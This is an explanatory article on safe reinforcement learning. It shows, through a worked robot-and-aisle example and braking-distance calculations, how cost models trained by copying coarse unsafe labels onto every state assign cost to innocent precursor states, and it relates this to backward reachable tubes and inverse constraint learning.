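# Over-penalization of innocent states by cost models trained on coarse unsafe labels

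## Learned safety costs and coarse unsafe labels

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error while keeping within limits on harm. Many methods express those limits as a cost, a number assigned to each situation the agent can get into. Some methods learn the cost from runs that a person or a monitoring program has labeled safe or unsafe. These labels are often coarse, with a single label covering a whole run and not showing when it went wrong. A *cost model*, a learned function that gives each situation its safety cost, can then assign a high cost to situations that merely came before the harm or alongside it. Such a situation is innocent if the agent could still have avoided the harm from there, and doomed if no course of action could have helped. Assigning a high cost to an innocent situation is *over-penalization*. An agent that trains on that cost tends to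 be too cautious, and it may learn to avoid the moves that would have prevented the harm.

### The constrained decision problem

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one time step, such as a robot's position and speed. An *action* is what the agent does next. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The new state depends, possibly with some randomness, only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability distribution over actions for each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, and so on. A *segment* is any unbroken stretch of a trajectory. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t.

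Safety enters through a second quantity. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, every step has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward r(s, a). The problem is then to

maximize E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ c_max,

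where both expectations run over the trajectories that the policy produces. The limit c_max is the *budget*, a word that *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) also uses for it. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible, and only feasible policies compete on reward.

The constraint limits an average. If a crash costs 1 and a policy crashes in one run out of twenty, its expected cost without discounting is 0.05, and any budget of 0.05 or more permits it. That is too lax for some uses, such as the example Kushwaha and colleagues give of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware, so the limit has to hold at every step. Setting c_max = 0 in the CMDP framework has much the same effect. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the policy has no chance of incurring one. A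 budget of zero is called *hard*, and any budget above zero is *soft*. The distinction matters for learned costs because a hard budget rules out any state that wrongly carries a cost, while under a soft budget visiting that state uses up part of the budget.

Many algorithms handle the constraint with a Lagrangian penalty. They train the policy on the adjusted reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a), where the multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward. After each round, they raise λ if the policy's expected cost is above c_max and lower it if the expected cost is below c_max.

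### Why the cost has to be learned

All of this assumes that the cost function c is given. Simulated benchmarks provide it, but elsewhere someone has to write it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use driving to show why this is difficult. The reward is easy to specify, since it can be the time taken to reach the destination. The cost function would have to cover every unsafe manoeuvre, such as aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, account for all nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and settle questions on which people disagree. Even a good cost function may take too much computation to evaluate at every step of a detailed simulation.

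Hand-written rules also fail when circumstances change. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), which presents a method for learning step-by-step costs from accept-or-reject labels, gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. Doing so at low speed to avoid a pothole may be right, but the same deviation at high speed on a clear road is dangerous. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but no fixed cost per second fits both cases. A person who watches the two drives can still tell which was acceptable, and the lay summary of *TraCeS* uses this to argue for learning costs from people's judgments of runs instead of writing rules by hand.

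Demonstrations by an expert who respects the constraint are another possible source. Chirra and colleagues point out that these are not always available, for instance when a robot arm moves in ways a human body cannot. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the agent therefore generates the trajectories, and an *evaluator*, either a person or a program, judges them between rounds of training. The evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts because people find these more natural than numbers and give them more consistently.

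### What the evaluator labels

Judging every state separately would give the most information, but it would take a lot of human effort. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, about teaching an agent its goal rather than its limits. Reinforcement learning systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score by hand. So they showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and each experiment with real human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Comparing two short clips was nearly as fast as comparing two single states, and considerably more useful for learning. Much of the effort therefore goes into making a judgement at all, which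 favours making fewer judgements on longer stretches of behaviour.

Some of the simulated running tasks in Low and colleagues' experiments last 1,000 steps. Labelling the safety of every step would take 1,000 verdicts per trajectory, while a verdict every 20 steps, their main setting for these tasks, takes 50, and a single verdict at the end takes one. Fewer verdicts mean less work for the evaluator but less detailed feedback for the learner. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the same trade-off for human preferences, where shorter trajectories allow finer feedback but require interrupting the person more often. It suggests that trainers or the learning agent might adjust the length during training.

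*State labels* are the finest labels, since each covers a single step. RLSF falls back on them in several of its test environments. In two families of tasks, the agent steers among small obstacles and touches them only briefly, so labeling a longer segment would obscure when the contact happened. In the driving simulator, the untrained policy behaved so badly that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe, and a cost model cannot learn from labels that never vary. Chirra and colleagues list this dependence on state labels among the limitations of their method.

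With *segment labels*, the evaluator in RLSF sees the complete trajectory and then judges it in consecutive segments of k steps. A prefix label is similar, but it always covers the trajectory from its beginning up to some checkpoint. If the first 20 steps pass and the first 40 do not, the labels show only that the first violation lies somewhere in steps 21 to 40.

*Trajectory labels* classify each run as a whole. RLSF uses them in all its environments except the ones just mentioned. In a small human study by Low and colleagues, an annotator watched a simulated running robot and marked the run as a violation if the robot fell within 150 steps. A trajectory can also be labeled "bad" without being unsafe. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) sorts trajectories by a reward threshold as well as the cost constraint, so its labels mix poor performance with danger,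 and learning a safety cost requires separating the two.

The *stop signal* is a different sort of label, because the evaluator acts during the run. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, study a teacher who halts the agent when it seems about to do something dangerous, after which the agent starts again from its initial state. Runs without a stop count as safe. They model the probability of a stop in state s as

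P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)]),

where the expectation is over what the teacher thinks the agent's policy π will do from s onwards. The numbers α and γ describe the teacher's caution, and this γ need not equal the discount factor of the task. Suppose the teacher is sure that a collision of cost 1 lies five steps ahead, with nothing costly before or after it. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the values in their simulations, the formula gives a 28% chance of a stop at once. With γ = 0.98 the chance is 60%.

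To test whether people behave like this, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine recorded episodes and report whether and when they would have intervened. In three of the four episodes whose timings they plot, some value of γ made the model stop close to when people typically did. A stop signal has an exact time, which a trajectory label lacks, but that time is when the teacher became alarmed. The state at that moment may well be a *precursor*, a state that comes before the violation, and if the teacher intervenes soon enough, the violation never happens.

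### One unsafe state is enough

In RLSF, an evaluator judges a segment or trajectory unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues considered basing the verdict on the number of unsafe states or leaving it to the evaluator's judgement, but rejected both because people would apply them less consistently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) has a similar rule for harms that can't be seen in any single state, under which a trajectory is unsafe if any stretch of behaviour in it is unsafe.

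Under this rule, a safe label is much more informative than an unsafe one. If each of the n states in a segment is either safe or unsafe, a safe label means that all n are safe. An unsafe label means only that at least one is unsafe, which leaves 2^n − 1 possible combinations. For a segment of 20 states, that is 1,048,575 combinations, ranging from one unsafe state to all twenty. Chirra and colleagues describe what happens when a learner nevertheless gives each state the label of its segment. Unsafe states are always labeled correctly, because their presence makes the segment unsafe. Safe states are labeled unsafe whenever their segment contains an unsafe state and safe otherwise, so every error marks a safe state as unsafe.

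Longer segments also make the informative label, "safe", rarer. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 99% of one-step segments would be safe, but only about 37% of 100-step segments and roughly 4 in 100,000 1,000-step segments would be. Real violations cluster, so these figures exaggerate the decline. Still, this effect explains why long segments were useless in the driving simulator, where the untrained policy was unsafe in far more than 1% of steps.

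This does not hold for every binary safety label. Low and colleagues assume that a trajectory becomes unacceptable only when its accumulated cost exceeds a tolerance that the learner never sees. In most of their experiments, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the tolerance is 25, so an accepted trajectory may contain up to 25 unsafe steps, and its acceptance does not show that any particular step was safe. The asymmetry also requires an evaluator who misses nothing. RLSF met this condition because a script with access to the true cost function supplied the labels. A person who missed a brief contact with an obstacle would wrongly clear the state in which it happened.

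### A robot and a narrow aisle

A small invented example has the same structure, with few enough states to count. A robot starts at S and has to reach a goal, G. It can take a long way round, L, or go through a narrow aisle, N. If it drives through the aisle at a sensible speed, it reaches G. If it drives too fast, it goes into a skid, K. From the skid it can brake, which puts it in state B, or fail to brake and crash, X. From B, holding the brake leads to G, and releasing it early leads to X. An episode ends at G or X.

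Only X is unsafe, so the true cost function is 1 at X and 0 everywhere else. With a hard budget, the robot must never reach X. The learner has only 100 trajectories, each with one label that an evaluator assigned without error by the any-unsafe-state rule.

| Trajectory | What happened | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-L-G | took the long way | 30 | safe |
| S-N-G | drove the aisle at a sensible speed | 22 | safe |
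| S-N-K-B-G | skidded, braked and held the brake | 8 | safe |
| S-N-K-B-X | skidded, braked and released too early | 12 | unsafe |
| S-N-K-X | skidded and did not brake | 28 | unsafe |

The 100 runs include 60 safe trajectories and 40 unsafe ones, and the question is which states a cost model should penalize. All 40 unsafe trajectories contain S, N, K and X. Every run begins at the start S, so a cost there would do little to help the robot choose between routes. The aisle N comes before every crash, but 30 of the runs that entered it reached the goal. The skid K also comes before every crash, and it is the last point at which the robot can begin to brake. Braking (B) occurred in 12 of the crashes, but skidding robots reached the goal only by braking.

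## Which states before a violation are innocent

In the aisle example, whether the skid K or the braking state B should have a cost depends on what the robot could still have done from that state. A list of crashes is not enough to determine this, but control theory offers a definition that is, which works backwards from the violation.

### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

The *failure set*, F, contains the states in which the violation itself occurs. For a car heading towards a wall, these are the states in which the car touches the wall. The *backward reachable tube* of F contains F and also every state from which the system cannot avoid entering F later. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, define it through its complement, the safe set:

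safe set = {s : some control policy keeps the system out of F for ever after s, whatever the disturbance does}.

The disturbance stands for wind, friction and anything else the model leaves out, and the definition assumes the worst disturbance within fixed limits. The tube consists of all states outside the safe set. States in F are unsafe, the other states in the tube are doomed, and states outside the tube are innocent. Authors use different terms. Qadri and colleagues call the whole tube the unsafe set, while Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call doomed states "irrecoverable".

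With finitely many states and no randomness, an algorithm can find the tube by starting with F and repeatedly adding every state from which all actions lead into the current set, until no new state qualifies. For continuous systems, Qadri and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats the problem as a game in which the controls are chosen to keep the system away from F and the disturbance is chosen to push it in. Solving the game gives each state a value for how close to F the system will come, and the states with a negative value form the tube.

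For a braking car, the boundary between doomed and innocent states is the stopping distance, which is v²/(2a) at speed v and maximum deceleration a. At 20 m/s, braking at 6 m/s², that is 400/12, or about 33 m. If the wall is 10 m away, the car is doomed, and will hit the wall at about 17 m/s even under full braking. If the wall is 40 m away, the car is innocent, because the driver can wait another third of a second before braking fully and still stop in time. If the driver hits the wall anyway, both states are precursors, although the car has not yet touched anything in either.

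Whether a state is innocent depends on the car's speed and brakes as well as its distance from the wall. A car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s needs only 8.3 m to stop, so it is innocent. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulates the same task with a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², which stops a car from 20 m/s in 20 m. At that speed, a car 25 m from the wall is innocent with these brakes and doomed with the weaker ones.

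The doomed part of a trajectory can be short. Thomas and colleagues point out that a driver never has to look further ahead than the time the car needs to stop, which is 3.3 seconds in the first example. If the car never exceeds 20 m/s and a log records ten states per second, at most 34 of the states before a crash are doomed, so more than 96% of the precursors in a 1,000-step log that ends in a crash are innocent. Thomas and colleagues build such a limit into their method by assuming that a violation follows within H* steps of any doomed state. This assumption would fail for a spacecraft that has burned the fuel it needs to return but can drift for months before a violation.

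In the aisle example, F contains only X. The robot can brake at K to reach B, then hold the brake at B to reach G. Because neither K nor B leads to X under every action, the backward procedure stops at once and the tube contains only X. S, L, N, K, B and G are therefore all innocent, and any cost on them is over-penalization. If the robot skidded too fast for braking to help, K and B would be doomed, but N would still be innocent because the robot could take the aisle at a sensible speed.

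### Risk under one policy and under every policy

K and B look unsafe in the example because the policy that produced the runs often failed to brake and often released the brake too early. Of the 48 runs that reached K, 40 crashed (83%), as did 12 of the 20 that reached B (60%).

In an appendix on random environments, Thomas and colleagues separate the two ideas by defining ν^π(s) as the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s under policy π, and ν*(s) as the lowest such probability any policy can achieve. For K, the runs give an estimate of 0.83 for ν^π, while ν* is 0 because a robot that brakes and holds the brake never crashes. Strictly, a state without a violation is doomed only if ν* = 1. Thomas and colleagues also define both quantities for state-action pairs. At K, the minimum crash probability is 1 if the robot doesn't brake and 0 if it does. A cost model that takes state-action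 pairs could therefore assign a cost to not braking and no cost to the skid itself.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use regions to make this distinction in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A state is feasible if some policy stays safe from it forever, and a particular policy's feasible region is the set of states from which that policy stays safe forever. This region always lies inside the set of all feasible states. The feasible states outside it are innocent, even though this policy goes on to a violation from them.

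The braking simulations in the 2024 tutorial by Yang and colleagues show how wide that gap can be. A controller that looked only a few steps ahead crashed from states where immediate full braking would have stopped the car. After 50 training steps, a learned policy left a safe region that it stayed inside after 10,000 steps, and the region from which such policies stay safe grew with training. The gap matters for methods such as RLSF that learn from the agent's own trajectories, because early in training many unsafe labels will come from poor actions in states that a better policy could have handled.

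In a random environment, calling a state innocent means choosing how much unavoidable risk to tolerate. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) uses a strict standard: a state is "potentially unsafe" if every action has some chance of leading directly to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. If holding the brake failed once in a thousand attempts, B and K would both be potentially unsafe. Thomas and colleagues instead set a threshold p and call a state p-irrecoverable if ν*(s) ≥ p. With p = 0.01, B and K would count as safe.

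### Costs on doomed states under a hard constraint

A cost model that puts a high cost on doomed states as well as unsafe ones has departed from the true cost function, which is positive only on F. Under a hard constraint, this error is harmless. Lemma 4.1 of Qadri and colleagues compares two problems:

maximize P(π) subject to J(π, 1_F) = 0,

maximize P(π) subject to J(π, 1_tube) = 0.

P is any measure of performance, 1_F equals 1 in F and 0 elsewhere, and J(π, 1_F) is the expected total that policy π accumulates by visiting F. By the lemma, both problems have the same set of best policies, because the two constraints permit the same policies. A policy that never enters F cannot enter the tube, since every trajectory from the tube ends in F, and a policy that never enters the tube cannot enter F, since F is part of the tube.

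The argument also works for any forbidden set that contains F and stays within the tube. So if the budget is zero and a learned cost is positive throughout F, the cost can make the best policy worse only by being positive on a state outside the tube. For example, forbidding the car to be 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s removes only policies that would hit the wall anyway, but forbidding it to be 40 m away at that speed also removes good policies.

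A cost on an innocent state does no harm if the best policy never goes there, but its effect can spread to other states. A skidding robot (K) can only move to B or X. If the designer forbids B as well as X, the backward procedure adds K to the tube of the enlarged forbidden set, even if the cost model gave K no cost.

The lemma holds only if episodes last long enough for unavoidable violations to occur. If an episode ended half a second before impact, a policy could end in a doomed state without a violation, and forbidding that state would change which policies qualify.

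Nor does the designer have to mark the doomed states. Thomas and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty on F alone will steer an optimal policy away from them. In their modified problem, a violation traps the agent, which then receives a reward of −C at every step. If rewards otherwise lie between r_min and r_max, the condition is

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^{H*} − r_max.

C must exceed about 0.41 when rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and the car's limit is 34 steps. The result assumes that the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions. Thomas and colleagues extend it to uncertain models whose predictions always include the true outcome.

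### What safe demonstrations reveal

Qadri and colleagues apply the lemma to *inverse constraint learning*, which infers a constraint from demonstrations by an expert who respects it. The learner knows the reward, so it can compute what an agent without the constraint would do. States that such an agent visits and the expert avoids are likely to be forbidden. An expert who avoids F, the wall or obstacle they had in mind, also avoids the tube, so the learner cannot distinguish the two from safe demonstrations.

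Theorem 4.2 shows that, under ideal conditions, the procedure recovers exactly the tube. The expert maximizes reward plus an entropy term, a bonus for randomness that gives every permitted course of action some probability. The learner starts with no constraint and optimizes the same objective, so it visits every state with positive probability. A classifier then learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. Its best possible output is

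c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each policy visits s. A state that makes up 2% of the learner's visits and 1% of the expert's scores log 2, or about 0.7. In the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else the expert's frequency is positive, so the score is finite. The states with infinite scores are therefore the tube, and one round of learning is enough to find them.

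The proof assumes that the expert visits every innocent state. If the expert in the aisle example always drove at a sensible speed, the demonstrations would contain no skids. K and B would then get infinite scores, and the classifier would group these two innocent states with X, making them forbidden. Demonstrations like the eight runs that skidded and recovered would prevent this.

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee. They suggest combining demonstrations from many tasks that share the same states, dynamics and constraint, so that states missing from one task can appear in another. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the same problem in their method, which uses a learned constraint to label the training data for a filter that corrects unsafe actions.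 When their simulated policy visits safe states that the expert does not, the learned constraint includes those states and is therefore too large.

To test the theory without a perfect learner, Qadri and colleagues used a simulated Dubins car, a simple vehicle described by its position and heading. The car had to reach a goal without entering a circular obstacle of radius 1, despite a disturbance that pushed it around. Its speed and turning controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in an agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in a less agile one. For each version, they trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran inverse constraint learning on the demonstrations alone and separately computed each version's true tube on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points.

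The less agile car had the larger tube, and the learned constraints resembled the computed tubes in both cases. It is less clear how closely they matched, because Qadri and colleagues plot accuracy, precision, recall and F1 over three training runs but give no values in the text. Precision matters most here, since it is the share of flagged states that belong to the reference set. If that set is the tube, one minus the precision is the share of flagged states that are innocent. In the text, they treat the scores as evidence that the method recovers the tube, but the plot's caption gives the failure set as the reference. Against that reference, correctly flagged doomed states would count as errors. They attribute the mistakes to limited expert coverage, which they could not easily improve because each extra task meant training another policy.

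Yang and Sibai provide an indirect check. In four simulated systems, including a Dubins car and a quadrotor, filters trained on labels from a learned constraint performed about as well as filters trained on true labels. They had to choose the score above which a state counts as unsafe, so the line between innocent and doomed states depends partly on a tuned threshold. They used 0.6 for two of the systems, 0.4 for the Dubins car and 0.3 for an inverted pendulum.

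None of this evidence concerns cost models trained on unsafe labels. The theorem relies on demonstrations never entering the tube, which makes a state's absence from them informative. An unsafe run contains innocent precursors along with any doomed ones, and a learner that copies the run's label to all its states marks both K and X as unsafe. The tube is still the right standard for judging such a model, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to meet it.

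### Moving a learned constraint to another system

Better brakes shrink the tube, even though the wall doesn't move, so a constraint learned as a tube depends on the system that supplied the demonstrations. Suppose the constraint is learned from cars that brake at 6 m/s² and then applied to a car that brakes at 10 m/s². At 20 m/s, it forbids the new car to be within 33 m of the wall, although that car needs only 20 m to stop. The states in the 13 m between are innocent for the new car, even though they are doomed for the cars in the demonstrations.

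Moving a constraint in the other direction, from strong brakes to weak ones, rules out no safe behaviour. A tube learned with the strong brakes forbids being within 20 m at 20 m/s, where a car with weak brakes can no longer avoid a violation anyway. Qadri and colleagues reach this conclusion for a source system so agile that its tube is no larger than F, but they predict excessive caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile system to a sluggish one. This prediction seems to be a mistake, because they also assume that the sluggish system's tube contains the other. Under that assumption, the constraint still rules out no safe behaviour, because from any state outside the larger tube, some policy keeps the sluggish system outside both tubes forever.

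Earlier results on transfer were more encouraging. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) report that their learned constraints carry over to agents with different bodies and rewards. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats their test, moving a cost function learned for a simulated four-legged "ant" to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped agent. The paper's reason for trying this is that constraints often belong to the environment, as traffic rules apply to all vehicles.

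That is true of the failure set, and the results need not conflict with the theory. An ant with two disabled legs is presumably less agile than a whole one, so the difference is in the harmless direction. Qadri and colleagues also observe that researchers in this field often use agile systems, whose tubes barely extend beyond F. A constraint learned on such a system will transfer well, but that success is weak evidence that constraints learned on heavy vehicles or vehicles with weak brakes will do the same.

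One proposed way to recover F itself is to learn constraints on several systems and keep only the states that every constraint forbids. Since the tubes are nested, this keeps the tube of the most agile system. For cars that brake at 6, 8 and 10 m/s², the result would still forbid being within 20 m at 20 m/s.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, get closer to F by assuming that the learner knows how the system moves. Their method looks for trajectories the system could have followed that would have done the task better than the expert's. If the expert was optimal, each of these must break the hidden constraint somewhere. The method divides the space into cells and calls a cell guaranteed unsafe only if every assignment of safe and unsafe cells that fits all the trajectories marks it unsafe. With a suitable grid, the true failure set is one of these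 assignments, so the guaranteed set contains no innocent or doomed cells. However, the method misses much of F, because for a system that moves at most Δx per step, it can identify only states within Δx of the failure set's edge. They tested it on three kinds of dynamics, learning a new constraint for each.

### Counting one violation several times

With a soft budget, costs on doomed states are no longer harmless, because they can make the policy much more cautious than the designer intended even when no innocent state has a cost. If each crash costs 1, a policy that crashes in one run out of twenty just meets a budget of 0.05 per run. If the cost model also puts a cost of 1 on each of ten doomed steps before every crash, each crash costs 11 and the expected total rises to 0.55. To stay within the budget, the policy can now crash in only one run out of 220.

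Rescaling the budget would solve this only if every doomed stretch had the same length. A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is already doomed with the weaker brakes. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the wall after 1.5 seconds, or 15 steps at ten steps per second. If the driver brakes fully, it hits after about 2.3 seconds, or 23 steps, but at 6 m/s instead of 20. Charging the same cost for every doomed step therefore gives braking a higher total cost than doing nothing.

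*Recovery RL* (2020) counts each violation once. Only violating states have a cost, that cost is always 1, and the episode ends there. Without discounting, the expected total cost is therefore the probability of a violation under the current policy. *Feasible Policy Iteration*, by Yang and colleagues, describes another way to count a violation once, the *constraint decay function* γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. The usual *cost value function* instead adds up the discounted cost of every violating step. If γ = 0.99 and a violation starts ten steps ahead, the decay function is 0.90 however long the violation lasts. The cost value function is 0.90 if the violation lasts one step and about 90 if it never ends. Both functions are zero for exactly the same states, so under a hard constraint the choice between them does not affect which policies are permitted.

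Learned constraints are rarely hard in the strict sense of allowing zero cost. Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but their network gives every state and action a cost above zero, so no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. They train with a very small positive budget instead, and under any positive budget the costs of doomed steps add up.

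## How copying a trajectory's label to its states raises their cost

RLSF trains its cost model by *label copying*. It gives every state the label of its segment, then trains a classifier to predict that label from the state. Chirra and colleagues derived formulas for the cost this assigns to each state, and the aisle example is small enough that the formulas can be checked by hand.

### The exact loss and its replacement

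Let p(s) be the model's estimate of the probability that state s is safe. RLSF estimates this for each pair of a state and an action, but states alone are enough to follow the argument. One unsafe state makes a whole segment unsafe, so the model's probability that the segment s_1, ..., s_n gets a safe label is the product

P = p(s_1) × p(s_2) × ... × p(s_n).

The usual way to fit such a model is to maximize the likelihood of the labels. This amounts to minimizing a loss that adds up

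−log P = −Σ log p(s_t) for each safe segment, and

−log(1 − P) for each unsafe segment.

Chirra and colleagues rejected this exact loss because long segments make it unstable. If the model gives each state in a 1,000-step segment a 99% probability of being safe, P is only about 0.00004. For an unsafe segment, the gradient of the loss with respect to each log p(s_t) is P/(1 − P), which almost vanishes when P is near 0 and grows without limit as P approaches 1. When they trained on the exact loss with trajectory labels, the gradients vanished or exploded within a few steps.

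Their *surrogate loss* keeps the term for safe segments. In the term for unsafe segments, it replaces 1 − P with the product of all the 1 − p(s_t), so that the loss for an unsafe segment becomes

−Σ log(1 − p(s_t)).

The quantity 1 − P is the probability that at least one state in the segment is unsafe, while the new product is the probability that all of them are. The surrogate loss therefore in effect copies an unsafe label to every state in the segment. But the loss splits into a separate term for each state, and an ordinary classifier can minimize it with stable gradients.

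Proposition 1 of the RLSF paper shows that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the exact loss, because "all unsafe" cannot be more probable than "at least one unsafe". For an unsafe segment of four states, each with p = 0.9, the probability that all are unsafe is 0.0001, which gives a surrogate loss of 9.2. The probability that at least one is unsafe is 0.34, which gives an exact loss of 1.1. A low surrogate loss therefore guarantees a low exact loss, but different cost functions can minimize the two losses. In the aisle example, only the true cost function reduces the exact loss to zero. Its surrogate loss is infinite because it treats S, N and K as certainly safe, although they occur in unsafe runs. The model that minimizes the surrogate loss averages a surrogate loss of 1.50 and an exact loss of 0.78 per run.

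The numerical problem can also be solved without copying a trajectory's label to its states. Low and colleagues fit a product of this kind directly by summing the logarithms of its factors and keeping each logarithm above −7. They report stable training on 1,000-step tasks, although they used a label every 20 steps. RLSF copies the labels because a plain classifier is easier to train.

### The learned costs in the aisle example

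Let d_g(s) and d_b(s) be how often state s occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The surrogate loss for that state is −d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p), which is smallest when d_g/p = d_b/(1 − p). Solving for p gives Proposition 2:

p_safe(s) = d_g(s) / (d_g(s) + d_b(s)).

RLSF then charges the state a cost of 1 if p_safe(s) < 1/2 and 0 otherwise. In other words, it charges every state that occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With one label for each of the robot's 100 runs, the costs are:

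| State | Visits in safe runs | Visits in unsafe runs | p_safe | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| L (long way) | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| N (aisle) | 30 | 40 | 0.43 | 1 | 0 |
| K (skid) | 8 | 40 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| B (braking) | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| X (crash) | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G (goal) | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model assigns the aisle, the skid and braking the same cost as the crash (X), although only the crash is unsafe. Copying produces 172 "unsafe" labels, of which 132 (77%) are on innocent states. S has 40 of these wrong labels, and the model assigns it no cost only because it also has 60 correct "safe" labels.

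Because d_g and d_b count time steps, a state's cost also depends on how long the robot spends there in each run. Suppose the robot spent two steps in the aisle on every safe run and one on every unsafe run. N would then have 60 safe visits and 40 unsafe ones, and the model would no longer assign it a cost, even though the aisle would be as dangerous as before.

Giving the model actions as well as states, as RLSF does, corrects some of these costs. Driving through the aisle at a sensible speed always ended safely, as did holding the brake, so neither has a cost. Failing to brake in a skid and releasing the brake early always led to a crash, so both have one. But starting to brake in a skid, which is the right action, still has a cost. Its p_safe is only 0.40 because 12 of the 20 robots that did it later released the brake too early.

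### Risk under the policy that collected the runs

When a violation ends the run and each label covers a whole run, p_safe(s) estimates the probability that the robot stays safe after reaching s. This probability is 1 − ν^π(s), where ν^π is the risk under the policy π that collected the data. For the skid, it is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. The cutoff of 1/2 therefore assigns a cost to any state from which that policy is more likely than not to crash. Whether a state is innocent depends instead on ν*, the lowest risk any policy can achieve, which is 0 at N, K and B.

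If a run continues after a violation, copying the trajectory's label also affects the states after the violation. In RLSF's Circle tasks, an agent drives in circles for 500 steps and incurs a cost whenever it is outside two boundaries. If it crosses a boundary for one step early on and then stays inside, copying labels all 500 steps unsafe, including those after it returns.

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, avoid this error by cutting off each unsafe run at its first violation. Hazard, one of their comparison methods, still partly copies labels. Its cost is the sum of two predictions: whether a state-action pair appears in any unsafe run, and whether it is the point where an unsafe run ended. On a map of a simulated highway, Hazard's costs were high close to other vehicles and fell quickly with distance. The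 effect of copying alone is unclear because the map combines both predictions, and the second adds cost exactly where runs ended. The map is therefore not clear evidence against the idea that copying spreads cost widely.

Designers of robot failure detectors also copy a run's label to its time steps, though copied labels suit failure detection better than cost estimation. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) studies detectors for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An existing detector called SAFE scores every time step for signs of failure, but its training data marks every step of a failed run as a failure, even while the robot is still working normally. In two of the paper's examples, SAFE raises the alarm too early or too late. The paper's new detector, fine-tuned on step-by-step labels for a few selected runs, detected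 failures more accurately. It also learned from irregularities in the robot's planned movements, so better labels may explain only part of the improvement.

*ActProbe* (2026) compares copied labels with gradual ones for the same kind of detector. The gradual labels give step t of a failed run of length T the value t/T, so early steps count only slightly as failures. With the robot policy π_0 on a set of simulated tasks, copied labels scored 91.6 at telling failed runs from successful ones, and gradual labels scored 93.1. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one. Neither was better on every measure, and *ActProbe* kept copied labels because they are simpler.

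This does not show that copying is harmless for a cost model. A detector can rank whole runs very well even if it gives normal early steps high failure scores. A monitor also has to predict what the current policy will do, so it should raise an alarm for a skid that ends in a crash 83% of the time. But a cost model has to guide the robot towards a better policy, and the 83% crash rate no longer applies under that policy.

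### What the learned cost guarantees

By Proposition 3, the error for a fixed policy π, meaning the learned total cost minus the true total cost, equals the expected discounted number of visits π makes to safe states with d_b > d_g. Without discounting, the policy that produced the 100 runs makes 0.70 visits per run to N, 0.48 to K and 0.20 to B, so the error is 1.38. The true cost is 0.40 per run and the learned cost is 1.78. The error depends on the policy as well as the cost model. It is 1 for a robot that always takes the aisle at a sensible speed and 0 for one that always takes the long way.

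This error is never negative, so any policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost (Corollary 1). This guarantee is weak, because a model that assigned a cost to every state would also satisfy it. It also depends on several assumptions.

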